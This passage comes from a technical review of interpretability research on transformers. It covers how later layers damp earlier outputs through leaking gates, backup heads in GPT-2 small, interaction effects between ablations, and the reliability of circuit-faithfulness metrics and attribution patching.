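where s is the share of that output it receives. This has the same form as the law that Ahmad and colleagues propose, with s as the dose. It also explains why the next layer seems to replace a missing output. At s = 0 the damping is gone and the 0.257 remains, and no part of the network has to respond to the loss.

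To find out whether damping depends on what the previous layer wrote, the researchers replaced its output with other vectors of the same length. One replacement was a random direction. Another was a random draw with the same statistical spread as that layer's outputs, so it resembled them in general without matching the content of any particular token. For Llama-3.2-1B, the results were roughly these:

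| Vector that the next layer receives | Damping | Net amount written at that rate | Share of the cancellation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own output | 0.50 | −0.25 | 100% |
| A random draw resembling that layer's outputs | 0.49 | −0.24 | 96% |
| A random direction | 0.43 | −0.17 | 70% |

Most of the cancellation would occur even for a meaningless vector. Across the six models with clear cancellation, damping that applies to any direction accounts for 55% to 70% of it. Extra damping of the kinds of direction that the previous layer usually writes accounts for another 26% to 41%. The remaining −2% to 12% is attributed to the content of the particular token.

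The result is less clear for models that cancel weakly. In Phi-3-mini, the layer would write 0.128 with the previous output missing, and damping subtracts 0.168, leaving −0.040. The output receives only 14% more damping than a random direction, but this extra damping makes up about half of the small net amount. Dam and Gopalakrishnan had decided in advance which results would refute their claim that most of the cancellation is unspecific, and the weakly cancelling models met that criterion. They also report that an earlier version of the comparison had not met it. I think the claim holds well for models with strong cancellation and remains doubtful for the rest.

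These figures exclude each layer's average output and five entries of the residual stream that are large at every token. With both included, as in Patrawala and colleagues' measurements, the share for random directions held up in five of the six models and the share for typical outputs in four.

A model that rejects bad proposals should also oppose the harmful parts of an output more than the helpful ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan split the MLP part of each output into the contributions of single neurons and sorted these by whether they raised or lowered the model's loss. The next layer's MLP damped the harmful contributions between 0.98 and 1.02 times as much as the helpful ones. The test was sensitive enough to find rejection, since it detected an artificial mechanism that removed a quarter of each of the strongest harmful contributions. The near-equal damping also counts against iterative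 inference as an explanation, because a layer that reduces the remaining error should not damp both kinds equally.

The two groups of responses that Patrawala and colleagues took as a sign of selection also appeared with the output from a different token, although the group of reinforced directions was smaller. A few findings still suggest that the response depends partly on content. In three models, layers damped directions for words that didn't fit the context 4% to 14% more than directions for words that did. Restoring what an MLP had erased also harmed predictions 1.3 to 3.5 times as much as adding a vector of the same size from another document. This may be because the erased material was wrong, or because later layers had adapted to its absence.

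In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the next layer cancels about a quarter of a random vector added before it, leaving roughly 0.75 of the vector. The toy layers that multiplied an edit by 0.7 were close to this, at least for random vectors about as long as a layer's own output. A real steering vector may be cancelled more or less, and the steering experiment in *Closed Gates Leak* didn't settle whether cancellation is why steering often needs large strengths.

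### Gates that don't quite close

Most of this damping comes from MLP neurons that are nominally off. In many recent models, each MLP neuron computes two values from the residual stream. It passes one, the gate, through an activation function such as SiLU or GELU, multiplies the result by the other value, and writes the product along a fixed output direction. A negative gate value is meant to turn the neuron off, but SiLU and GELU return slightly negative values there instead of zero, down to −0.28 for SiLU.

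If a neuron's gate reading is −1, SiLU returns −0.27. If its other reading is 2, the neuron then writes −0.54 times its output direction. When that direction points the same way as the one it reads, the neuron writes against its own input. One such neuron has little influence, but 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token, and in most of the models the majority of neurons have output directions that point along their input. In the ten gated models tested, neurons with closed gates supplied 71% to 140% of the damping. The share can exceed 100% because other neurons push the opposite way.

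Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by making closed gates return exactly zero. When they changed one MLP at a time, the average similarity between its layer and the previous one rose from −0.22 to 0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B and from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They also phased out the closed gates' negative values while training Qwen2.5-0.5B on another 249 million tokens. The cancellation disappeared, and the rest of the network did not rebuild it. The model's predictions also got worse, so they trained comparison models that lost as much performance through changes to the open gates. Those models kept their cancellation, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for its disappearance.

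Training without the leak from the start gave a more mixed result. In one small model design, the ordinary version cancelled slightly in all three training runs, while the version without the leak cancelled in only one of four, after both had reached the same loss. The difference was reversed in a public pair of models with 1.3 billion parameters, where neither cancels but the one whose closed gates return exactly zero comes closer. Leaking gates therefore explain the cancellation in the released models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, but a network may be able to develop opposition in other ways.

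### Which parts of the dispute are settled?

These experiments show that later components oppose earlier ones even when nothing has been removed. Removing an earlier component's output also removes some of that opposition, which looks like repair although no component has changed its behaviour. For the strongest true-or-false neurons and for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, there is little reason left to think that compensation is a response to damage. Given the reply by Dam and Gopalakrishnan, propose-and-reject is also a poor explanation of cancellation between adjacent layers in models where that cancellation is strong.

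The leaking-gate explanation doesn't fit the Hydra effect, because the Chinchilla model and GPT-2 have plain MLPs without gates. GPT-2 does damp the previous layer's output, but through active neurons whose output directions oppose their input directions. The depths don't match either. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured layers between about one eighth and five eighths of the way through each model, whereas compensation in the Chinchilla model was most regular at layer 23 of 32. Nobody has yet shown how much of the compensation after an ablation comes from general damping and how much from units that oppose one particular signal.

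Some heads may still be idle backups, which act only when other heads fail. Removing the name movers in GPT-2 small exposes heads that look unimportant in the intact model, and a linear response to swapped names doesn't explain all of them. A clearer test would scale the name movers' whole output down to zero in small steps, with the normalisation scale frozen. A head that always responds would change its output steadily from the first step, while an idle backup would do nothing until most of the name movers' output was gone.

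## Why do the effects of separate edits fail to predict their joint effect?

Removing an idle backup head alone has no effect, so it looks the same in a list of separate effects as a head that never matters, even if removing it together with the head it replaces would ruin the model's answer. Such a list also leaves out other relations between components, including ones that make the joint damage smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

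### Three ways to combine two inputs

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. The AND and OR gates are the ones from the discussion of noising and denoising. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other.

They built all three in a one-layer toy transformer. Heads A₁ and A₂ each write 1 into a single number x, except in the ADDER version, where A₂ writes 1.5. An MLP then turns x into the output. ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

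| Gate | MLP computes | Both heads | Without A₁ | Without A₂ | Without either | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The separate effects sum to zero in the OR gate and to twice the joint effect in the AND gate. They sum to the joint effect only in the ADDER gate. A negative interaction between two removals means that removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, and a positive interaction means that it does less.

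Noising one input at a time can miss an OR gate, and denoising one at a time can miss an AND gate. Either method reveals every input of an ADDER gate. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they can miss OR gates. A greedy search removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if nothing changes. On an OR gate, it drops the first input it tests and then keeps the second, which now looks essential, so the order of testing decides which input ends up in the circuit. Gradient methods estimate each input's effect with the other still in place, so they miss both.

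Chen and colleagues used this difference to sort the connections that GPT-2 small uses for the IOI task. They labelled a connection AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it both ways. Then they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little damage. For ADDER connections, removing a second one clearly increased the damage.

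This supports the labels, but the boundaries between them depend partly on choices in the method. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections end up labelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore kept equal numbers, which they treat as an assumption. They also measured damage by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. For small changes in the logits, it grows roughly with the square of the change. Two equal changes that add exactly in logits can therefore produce four times the KL divergence of either one alone, which makes ADDER connections look as if they interact.

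The OR and AND labels fit the heads' functions. OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a previous-token head and a head that detects repeated names.

### More than two components

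With three components, pairs no longer tell the whole story. The joint effect is

effect(A, B, C) = effect(A) + effect(B) + effect(C) + I(A, B) + I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C)

where the three-way interaction I(A, B, C) is whatever the single and pairwise terms leave over:

I(A, B, C) = effect(A, B, C) − effect(A, B) − effect(A, C) − effect(B, C) + effect(A) + effect(B) + effect(C)

Suppose the output is 1 when all three components work and 0 when they are all gone. The terms depend on how many components the output needs:

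| Output when some components are missing | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing two | Effect of removing all three | Each pairwise term | Three-way term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if any one works | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 if at least two work | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| 1 only if all three work | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| One third for each that works | −1/3 | −2/3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

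In the first row, an experimenter could test every component and every pair without finding an effect. In the second, the pairwise terms sum to −3, three times the true damage, and the three-way term of +2 brings the total to −1. Including the pairwise terms but not the three-way term can therefore make a prediction worse.

For any number of components, the joint effect is the sum of one term for each non-empty subset. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for noising, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the same expansion to search for backups. The expansion is an identity, so it holds for any network and explains nothing by itself. It also has too many terms to compute in full. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit, for example, have 325 pairs but more than 67 million non-empty subsets.

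Researchers can shorten it by treating a group of heads as one component. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* did this with 30 heads in GPT-2 small, using the benefit the model gets from repeated text as the score:

| Heads removed | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% |
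| All 30 | 94.7% |

Removing head 4.11 and the other 24 heads separately causes losses that sum to 15.4% of the benefit, but removing them together loses 72.9%. Their interaction is therefore −57.5 percentage points, which looks like redundancy. Removing the induction heads alone loses 60.8%. Added to the 72.9%, that makes 133.7%, but removing all these heads together loses only 94.7%, so the interactions that involve the induction heads total +39 points. Most of that positive total was unavoidable, since a model can hardly lose much more than 100% of a benefit.

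The total loss is larger than the sum over three groups (76.2%) but smaller than the sum over two (133.7%), so a claim that heads "add up to more than their parts" means little unless it specifies the groups.

### The interaction inside a single patch

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that patching even one component involves an interaction. The patched component carries information from one prompt, while the rest of the stream at that point, which they call the bypass, still comes from the other. For an attention head, the bypass is everything earlier layers wrote plus the outputs of the other heads in the same layer.

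Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the score in the clean run when component M has its output from the corrupted run. Noising measures the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The difference between them is an interaction term:

NIE = PIE + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

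INT is the interaction effect defined earlier, where one edit corrupts M and the other corrupts its bypass. The names come from causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it takes, but their usage varies. Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

The mathematics also doesn't fully justify the word "pure". Both quantities measure M's effect in a particular setting, the clean run for NIE and the corrupted run for PIE. One could equally call NIE the basic quantity and subtract INT to get PIE.

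The two can disagree drastically. These are averages over 1,000 IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, with corrupted sentences that contain three unrelated names. A positive NIE or PIE means that the head's clean output helps the correct name:

| Head | Role | Noising (NIE) | Denoising (PIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| 5.5 | induction head | 1.08 | 0.02 | +1.06 |
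| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | 1.21 | −0.02 | +1.24 |
| 10.7 | negative head | −1.25 | −1.61 | +0.37 |

Nothing promotes "Mary" in the corrupted run, so inserting the clean output of head 9.9 raises the score by 2.58. Removing that output from the clean run lowers the score by only 0.29 because other components compensate for most of the removed effect. Heads 5.5 and 8.6 help identify "John" as the name to avoid. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run has almost no effect, since the heads it works with are still corrupted and the sentence contains no "Mary" for a later head to copy.

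Each method therefore ranks a different group of heads too low. Noising ranks head 9.9 12th of the model's 144 heads, and it moves the four backup heads that behave like name movers from ranks 4 to 12 down to ranks 15 to 128. Denoising ranks head 9.9 first, but it places only one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name in the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit, while noising places all nine there.

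### When is the interaction small?

The size of INT depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the score is as a function of the stream. Call the two movements δM and δB. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δMᵀ H δB

|INT| ≤ |δM| × |δB| × K

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four runs, and K is the strongest curvature anywhere in that region.

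Suppose the stream is a single number x, the score is x², and the corrupted run has x = 0. In the clean run, the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. The score is 9 in the clean run, 4 with only the component corrupted, 1 with only the bypass corrupted, and 0 in the corrupted run. INT is therefore 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4, which equals the score's second derivative (2) times the component's contribution (1) times the bypass's contribution (2). If the score were linear in x, its second derivative would be zero, and INT would be zero no matter how much the component and bypass added.

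When the researchers gradually moved a head's output from its clean value to its corrupted one, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as expected from the formula. By the same reasoning, the interference between two steering vectors should grow with the strength of each.

The bound explains why interactions arise but doesn't yet give useful numbers for distant edits. Khemais derives a similar expression for ablations at two layers. Evaluating it requires a limit on how strongly an attention head can respond when one earlier token changes. Khemais found such a limit, checked it at 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and saw no violations. The limits have not yet been chained across all the layers between two edits, and Khemais expects the result to be loose.

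The choice of corrupted prompt has a large influence on the interaction because it determines both distances. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, then compared the rankings:

| Task | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names swapped | 0.919 |
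| Completing a range of years | first year changed to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. Some of that drop may be noise. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and if most of them barely affect the task, their order in either ranking is close to arbitrary.

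An experimenter could avoid most of the interaction by using very similar prompts, but the experiment would then test fewer of the functions that heads perform. Swapping the names still leaves one name that occurs twice, so a head that only detects repetition does much the same thing in both runs. All four induction heads of the IOI circuit, including head 5.5, then drop out of the top 26. Head 5.5 ranks second when noising uses unrelated names.

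Interactions are also mostly absent in artificial models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no INT above 0.00001 for any component or pair of prompts. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

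Tracr stores each variable in separate directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. So an interaction can arise only if one operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changed, for instance by comparing two counts. Trained models don't separate variables this strictly. Recovering Tracr circuits perfectly therefore barely tests whether a method can handle the interactions that make circuits in language models hard to find.

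### What makes the joint damage larger or smaller?

Call the drop in the score from removing B its contribution. The interaction depends on how removing A changes that contribution.

If A's presence makes B more useful, removing both does less damage than the sum. If A's presence makes B less useful, or makes it harmful, removing both does more. Here are some cases from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, with components of the year task marked:

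| A | B | B's contribution with A | B's contribution without A | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | Backup head 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | larger than the sum |
| MLP 1 (year task) | MLP 2 | 0.52 | 0.73 | larger |
| Three name movers | Negative head 10.7 | −1.25 | 0.27 | larger |
| Induction head 5.5 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | 1.21 | 0.71 | smaller |
| MLP 0 (year task) | MLP 2 | 0.52 | 0.13 | smaller |
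| The 26 circuit heads | The other 118 heads | 1.44 | −1.08 | smaller |
| Three name movers | Backup head 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | about equal |

The first two rows show overlap. Head 10.2 matters more once the name movers are removed, and the two MLPs each do part of the same work. In the third row, head 10.7 opposes what the name movers write, so its opposition disappears when they are removed. Backup and opposition produce the same sign, so a joint effect larger than the separate effects predict does not prove that there is a backup.

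The fourth and fifth rows are chains in which B uses what A supplies, so the separate effects count part of B's contribution twice.

INT can't replace these tests because it combines a head's interactions with all its partners into one number. Head 10.10 has an INT of −0.37, which suggests that another component can perform its function, yet removing the name movers leaves its contribution almost unchanged. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have positive INT, but they interact with the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways.

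In the sixth row, removing more of the model does less damage, as it did on 860 of the 1,000 sentences. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit works, and ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

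If the intact model's logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating every head reduces the difference between the names to nearly zero, while ablating only the circuit shifts it to about one logit in favor of the wrong name. These are resample ablations, so when only the circuit is ablated, the remaining heads still act on the original sentence and the model processes a mixture of two prompts.

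### Components that gradients overrate

Overlap can be so extensive that a whole group of components looks unimportant. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each transformer had 20 components (16 heads and 4 MLPs). Ye ranked the components by the size of their weight gradients and by how much accuracy fell when each was removed. "Gradient Bloats" are components that rank at least six places higher by gradient than by accuracy loss.

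Removing one of these components cost 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on average. Removing them together cost 43.8 points, about 14 times as much.

That ratio overstates the interaction because it compares the joint loss with the average single loss instead of the sum of the single losses. The ten models had a total of 35 overrated heads, about 3.5 each. If every joint removal included all of a model's overrated heads, the single losses would add up to about 11 points on average, and the joint loss was roughly four times that. The result varied widely between models. In one, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14, so the joint loss could have been smaller than the sum. In another, removing heads one at a time changed almost nothing, but removing them together took accuracy from 73% to zero.

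Two edits whose effects on the logits add exactly can still show an interaction when their effects are measured by accuracy, as they can with probability. Accuracy can create this interaction because a list counts as correct only if every number in it is right.

The evidence for overlap is still fairly strong, especially in the models where single removals had no effect. It also casts doubt on the word "overrated", because Ye judges the gradients against single removals, which fail to show the importance of parts that overlap. A high ranking may be closer to correct for a group whose removal can destroy the model's accuracy.

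### Layers that run twice

An experiment on repeated layers found mostly the opposite. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, present Accordion, the variable-depth model whose layer pairs served as an early example of uneven interaction. It has 24 layers, and at its deepest setting layers 7 to 18 each run twice in a row. The researchers removed only what a layer writes on its second run and let everything later recompute. The damage below is the rise in prediction error, in thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is the unit of error when one uses natural logarithms):

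| Layers whose second run is removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint effect as share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 103% |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |

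Removing the second runs of three adjacent layers together did only 15% to 33% as much harm as the sum of removing each one separately. When the layers were spaced apart, the joint harm almost equalled the sum. By the rule above, a layer's second run must help much more when its neighbours also run twice. The neighbours' second runs may even make it necessary, if they leave the residual stream in a state that the next layer has to correct.

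Training could explain part of this. Accordion was trained with 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 repeated layers, always starting from layer 7. Removing the second runs of layers 16 to 18 together therefore returns the model to a setting it was trained on, while removing only one of them does not. But removing any of the other three adjacent groups leaves the model in a setting it was not trained on, and the joint effects of those removals are also far below the sum of the separate effects.

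Distance between layers isn't a sufficient explanation either. The adjacent and spaced groups contain different layers, and removing adjacent layers 9 and 10 together had almost the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. Opposition between neighbouring layers may be a better clue. The second-run outputs of layers 7, 8, 10 and 11 point partly against what the next layer writes on its first run. Among the five adjacent pairs tested, the three whose earlier layer is one of these four had joint effects of 47% to 77% of the sum, compared with 87% and 97% for the other two. Five pairs are too few to settle this, and Zhang and colleagues point out that showing compensation would require measuring how later layers respond to each removal.

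The effects of two removals can also partly cancel inside one layer. Removing what layer 8's MLP writes on its second run caused damage of 10.23, but removing the attention output as well reduced the damage to 9.07. For all twelve repeated layers, the separate effects sum to 53.30 while the joint effect is 13.38, so adding up single removals would overstate the benefit of the extra depth about fourfold.

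## What does compensation do to claims about circuits?

Researchers build most circuits from the effects of edits made one at a time, so anything that distorts those effects also distorts the circuit. Compensation can make an important component look minor and its backup look irrelevant. The resulting circuit may match the full model when both are intact but respond differently when an experimenter removes the same part from each.

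### How researchers find and score a circuit

A circuit is a list of components, or of edges between them. An edge carries one component's output to another. Ablating the edge from head A to head B changes what B receives from A, but all other components still receive A's original output. The usual search ablates components or edges one at a time, keeps those whose removal hurts the behaviour and drops the rest.

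Researchers then test the whole circuit at once. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish four tests:

| Prompt | Edit | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | corrupt the circuit | the behaviour breaks |
| Corrupted | restore the circuit | the behaviour returns |
| Clean | corrupt everything else | the behaviour survives |
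| Corrupted | restore everything else | the behaviour stays absent |

If a circuit leaves out a backup head that is completely idle in the intact model, it would fail only the test that corrupts the circuit on a clean prompt. Only that test removes the circuit's output while leaving the backup head able to respond.

The most common faithfulness score comes from corrupting everything else on a clean prompt:

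faithfulness = logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model

Wang and colleagues measured 87% for their IOI circuit. Completeness requires a further removal. Let r be the amount by which the logit difference falls when the experimenter removes a chosen set of heads. Then

incompleteness = |r(full model) − r(circuit)|

If removing the name movers lowers the performance of the full model by 0.3 and that of the circuit by 0.8, the incompleteness is 0.5, no matter how faithful the circuit was before the removal.

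### What single removals miss

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers and the eight known backup heads of GPT-2 small, first one at a time and then in groups. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

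The name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, yet removing all three lowers it by only 0.28. The backups look just as dispensable on their own. Only removing both groups together shows how much the model depends on them.

A completely idle backup can be impossible to detect with the usual measurements on the intact model. Let q be 1 if the main component works and b be 1 if the backup does, and let the output be q + (1 − q)b. With q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup changes nothing and its gradient is zero, just as for an irrelevant head. Once the main component is gone, however, the output equals b. This is the OR gate again, and Gong and colleagues use it to prove that no score based on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone can always tell a backup from an irrelevant head.

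The proof doesn't cover every clue in the intact model. Before any removal, the real backups together contribute 0.57 and attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads do.

Rushing and Nanda argue that a circuit's main components should remain visible despite repair, because repair on ordinary text is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. To decide whether a component belongs in a circuit, researchers need to know only that it matters. If one head has ten times the effect of another and repair hides 60% of the larger effect, the first head's measured effect is still four times the second's. They add that repair may be complete or excessive on some narrow tasks, and that uneven repair can put borderline components on the wrong side of the cut-off.

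IOI is one of those narrow tasks, and removing the name movers there causes a loss of only about a ninth of their direct contribution. Even so, name mover 9.9 ranked high enough under noising to enter a 26-head circuit. The reply holds up fairly well for main components, but it doesn't help with backups, which have small effects because they do little while the main components are intact.

### Ranking heads by how much their importance grows

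Conditional co-ablation looks for backups by removing the main components first. The experimenter has to supply this primary set, here the three name movers. The method then takes five steps:

1. Run the model on 96 IOI sentences and record the logits for the next word.
2. Zero each of the other 141 heads in turn and record how the logits change.
3. Zero the whole primary set and record the new logits.
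4. With the primary set still missing, zero each of the 141 heads in turn and record the further change.
5. Convert every change into a size, subtract each head's size in step 2 from its size in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change is its variance under the intact model's own predictions:

size = Σ p(i) × (v(i) − v̄)²

where v(i) is the change in the logit of token i, p(i) is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. A shift shared by all tokens counts as zero, and changes to improbable tokens count for little. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer.

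A head with a size of 0.5 in both conditions scores zero, even if it is important, while a head that rises from 0.01 to 0.10 scores 0.09. The size ignores direction, so a head that switches from opposing an answer to supporting it equally strongly also scores zero. The change in a head's effect includes every interaction term that links it to the primary set, so the experimenter doesn't have to measure those terms separately.

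Gong and colleagues also measured how much the heads directly contributed to the logit difference:

| | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The paper attributes the repair to the backup heads, but the other 133 heads gained 1.16, slightly more than the backups' 1.11. Those 133 include the negative heads, which probably account for much of the gain.

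### How good is the evidence for the method?

The ranking placed a known backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time, a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by removing each one separately from the intact model scored 0.603. Ranking them only by measurements taken after the name movers were removed scored 0.758, because heads that had been important all along still ranked highly. Most of the ranking's accuracy therefore comes from comparing the two conditions.

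The resulting list is less accurate than the score of 0.941 suggests. Only four of the top eight heads were known backups, and the top 20 included six. With only eight backups among 141 heads, a few false alarms are enough to push real backups down the list. Simpler clues also did well on this task. Attention to the correct name alone scored 0.96, though using it requires knowing what name movers do.

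The control experiment is more convincing. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the team kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and size of the change to the output. With these as the primary set, the average score on new sentences was about 0.40, worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, since general damage to the model doesn't reproduce it.

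Three further tests compared different choices of eight heads. The freezing test removed the name movers and held the chosen heads at their ordinary outputs so they couldn't respond. The completeness test added the chosen heads to a circuit without backups, which had an incompleteness of 0.47 before the addition. The knockout test removed the chosen heads along with the name movers, then measured the gap between the resulting logit difference and the one obtained by removing the name movers and the known backups.

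| Eight heads chosen by | Known backups among them | Extra loss when frozen | Incompleteness | Distance from known knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effect | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Chance (average) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

Freezing the known backups caused a loss of 0.57, so the heads chosen by growth clearly take part in the repair. The chosen heads also halved the incompleteness, bringing it below the documented circuit's 0.30. But a set with only one known backup lowered it further, so a circuit can give the right total response with the wrong heads. Gong and colleagues describe the knockout as a close match to the known one. It was considerably closer to the known one than a random choice was in the full distribution over next words, but only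 modestly closer in logit difference.

Evidence beyond IOI is weaker. The team tested four kinds of primary set with three prompt formats each, and compared each head's growth with the repair lost when they froze that head. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by growth. Those ten added more damage than ten random heads in all eight models, but more than the ten heads with the largest separate effects in only five, so the second round of measurements didn't reliably improve the choice of heads.

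### Fast estimates and cancelling effects

Testing every component by ablation can be too expensive in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion separate neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all the patching effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

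estimated effect = (n′ − n) · gradient of the score with respect to n

where n is a component's activation on the clean prompt and n′ its activation on the corrupted one.

Compensation magnifies errors in this estimate. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.00 and later layers cancel 0.90 of it, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the later response by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. The total is then underestimated by 90%, and the component may drop off the list.

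GradDrop is the correction. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output, which is equivalent to holding that output at its clean value. When the blocked layer is one that compensates, the cancellation eases and the component's estimate rises. The final estimate is

(1 / (L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with layer l blocked|

for a model with L layers. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer removes its direct effect. In the example, with 32 layers, the estimate rises from 0.01 to about 0.04. That is still below the true 0.10, but it may be enough for the component to reach the shortlist that researchers check by real patching.

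AtP\* combines GradDrop with a separate correction for the attention softmax, which GIM handles differently. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that plain AtP had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

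GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation rarely recurs at the same component. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. It also doesn't solve the problem of idle backups, since it works on the intact model. In the comparison by Gong and colleagues, it scored 0.665 for recovering the backups and ranked none of them in its top eight. Taking the difference between GradDrop estimates before and after removing the name movers raised the score to 0.938.

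AtP also has sources of error other than cancellation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that AtP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the results of real patching on individual edges. A newer correction uses second derivatives to capture some of the curvature that AtP ignores. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) applied it only to components flagged as unreliable, between 7% and 19% of the total, and cut the median error by 10% to 30% depending on the model.

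### The same circuit under different ablations

A faithfulness score also depends on the ablation method, including what replaces the ablated activations. Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit with several reasonable methods. The original 87% came from mean-ablating whole components outside the circuit at particular token positions. Other combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position lowered them again. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole components, and ablating edges at specific token positions gave a median well over 100%. This last result is awkward because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by edges and positions.

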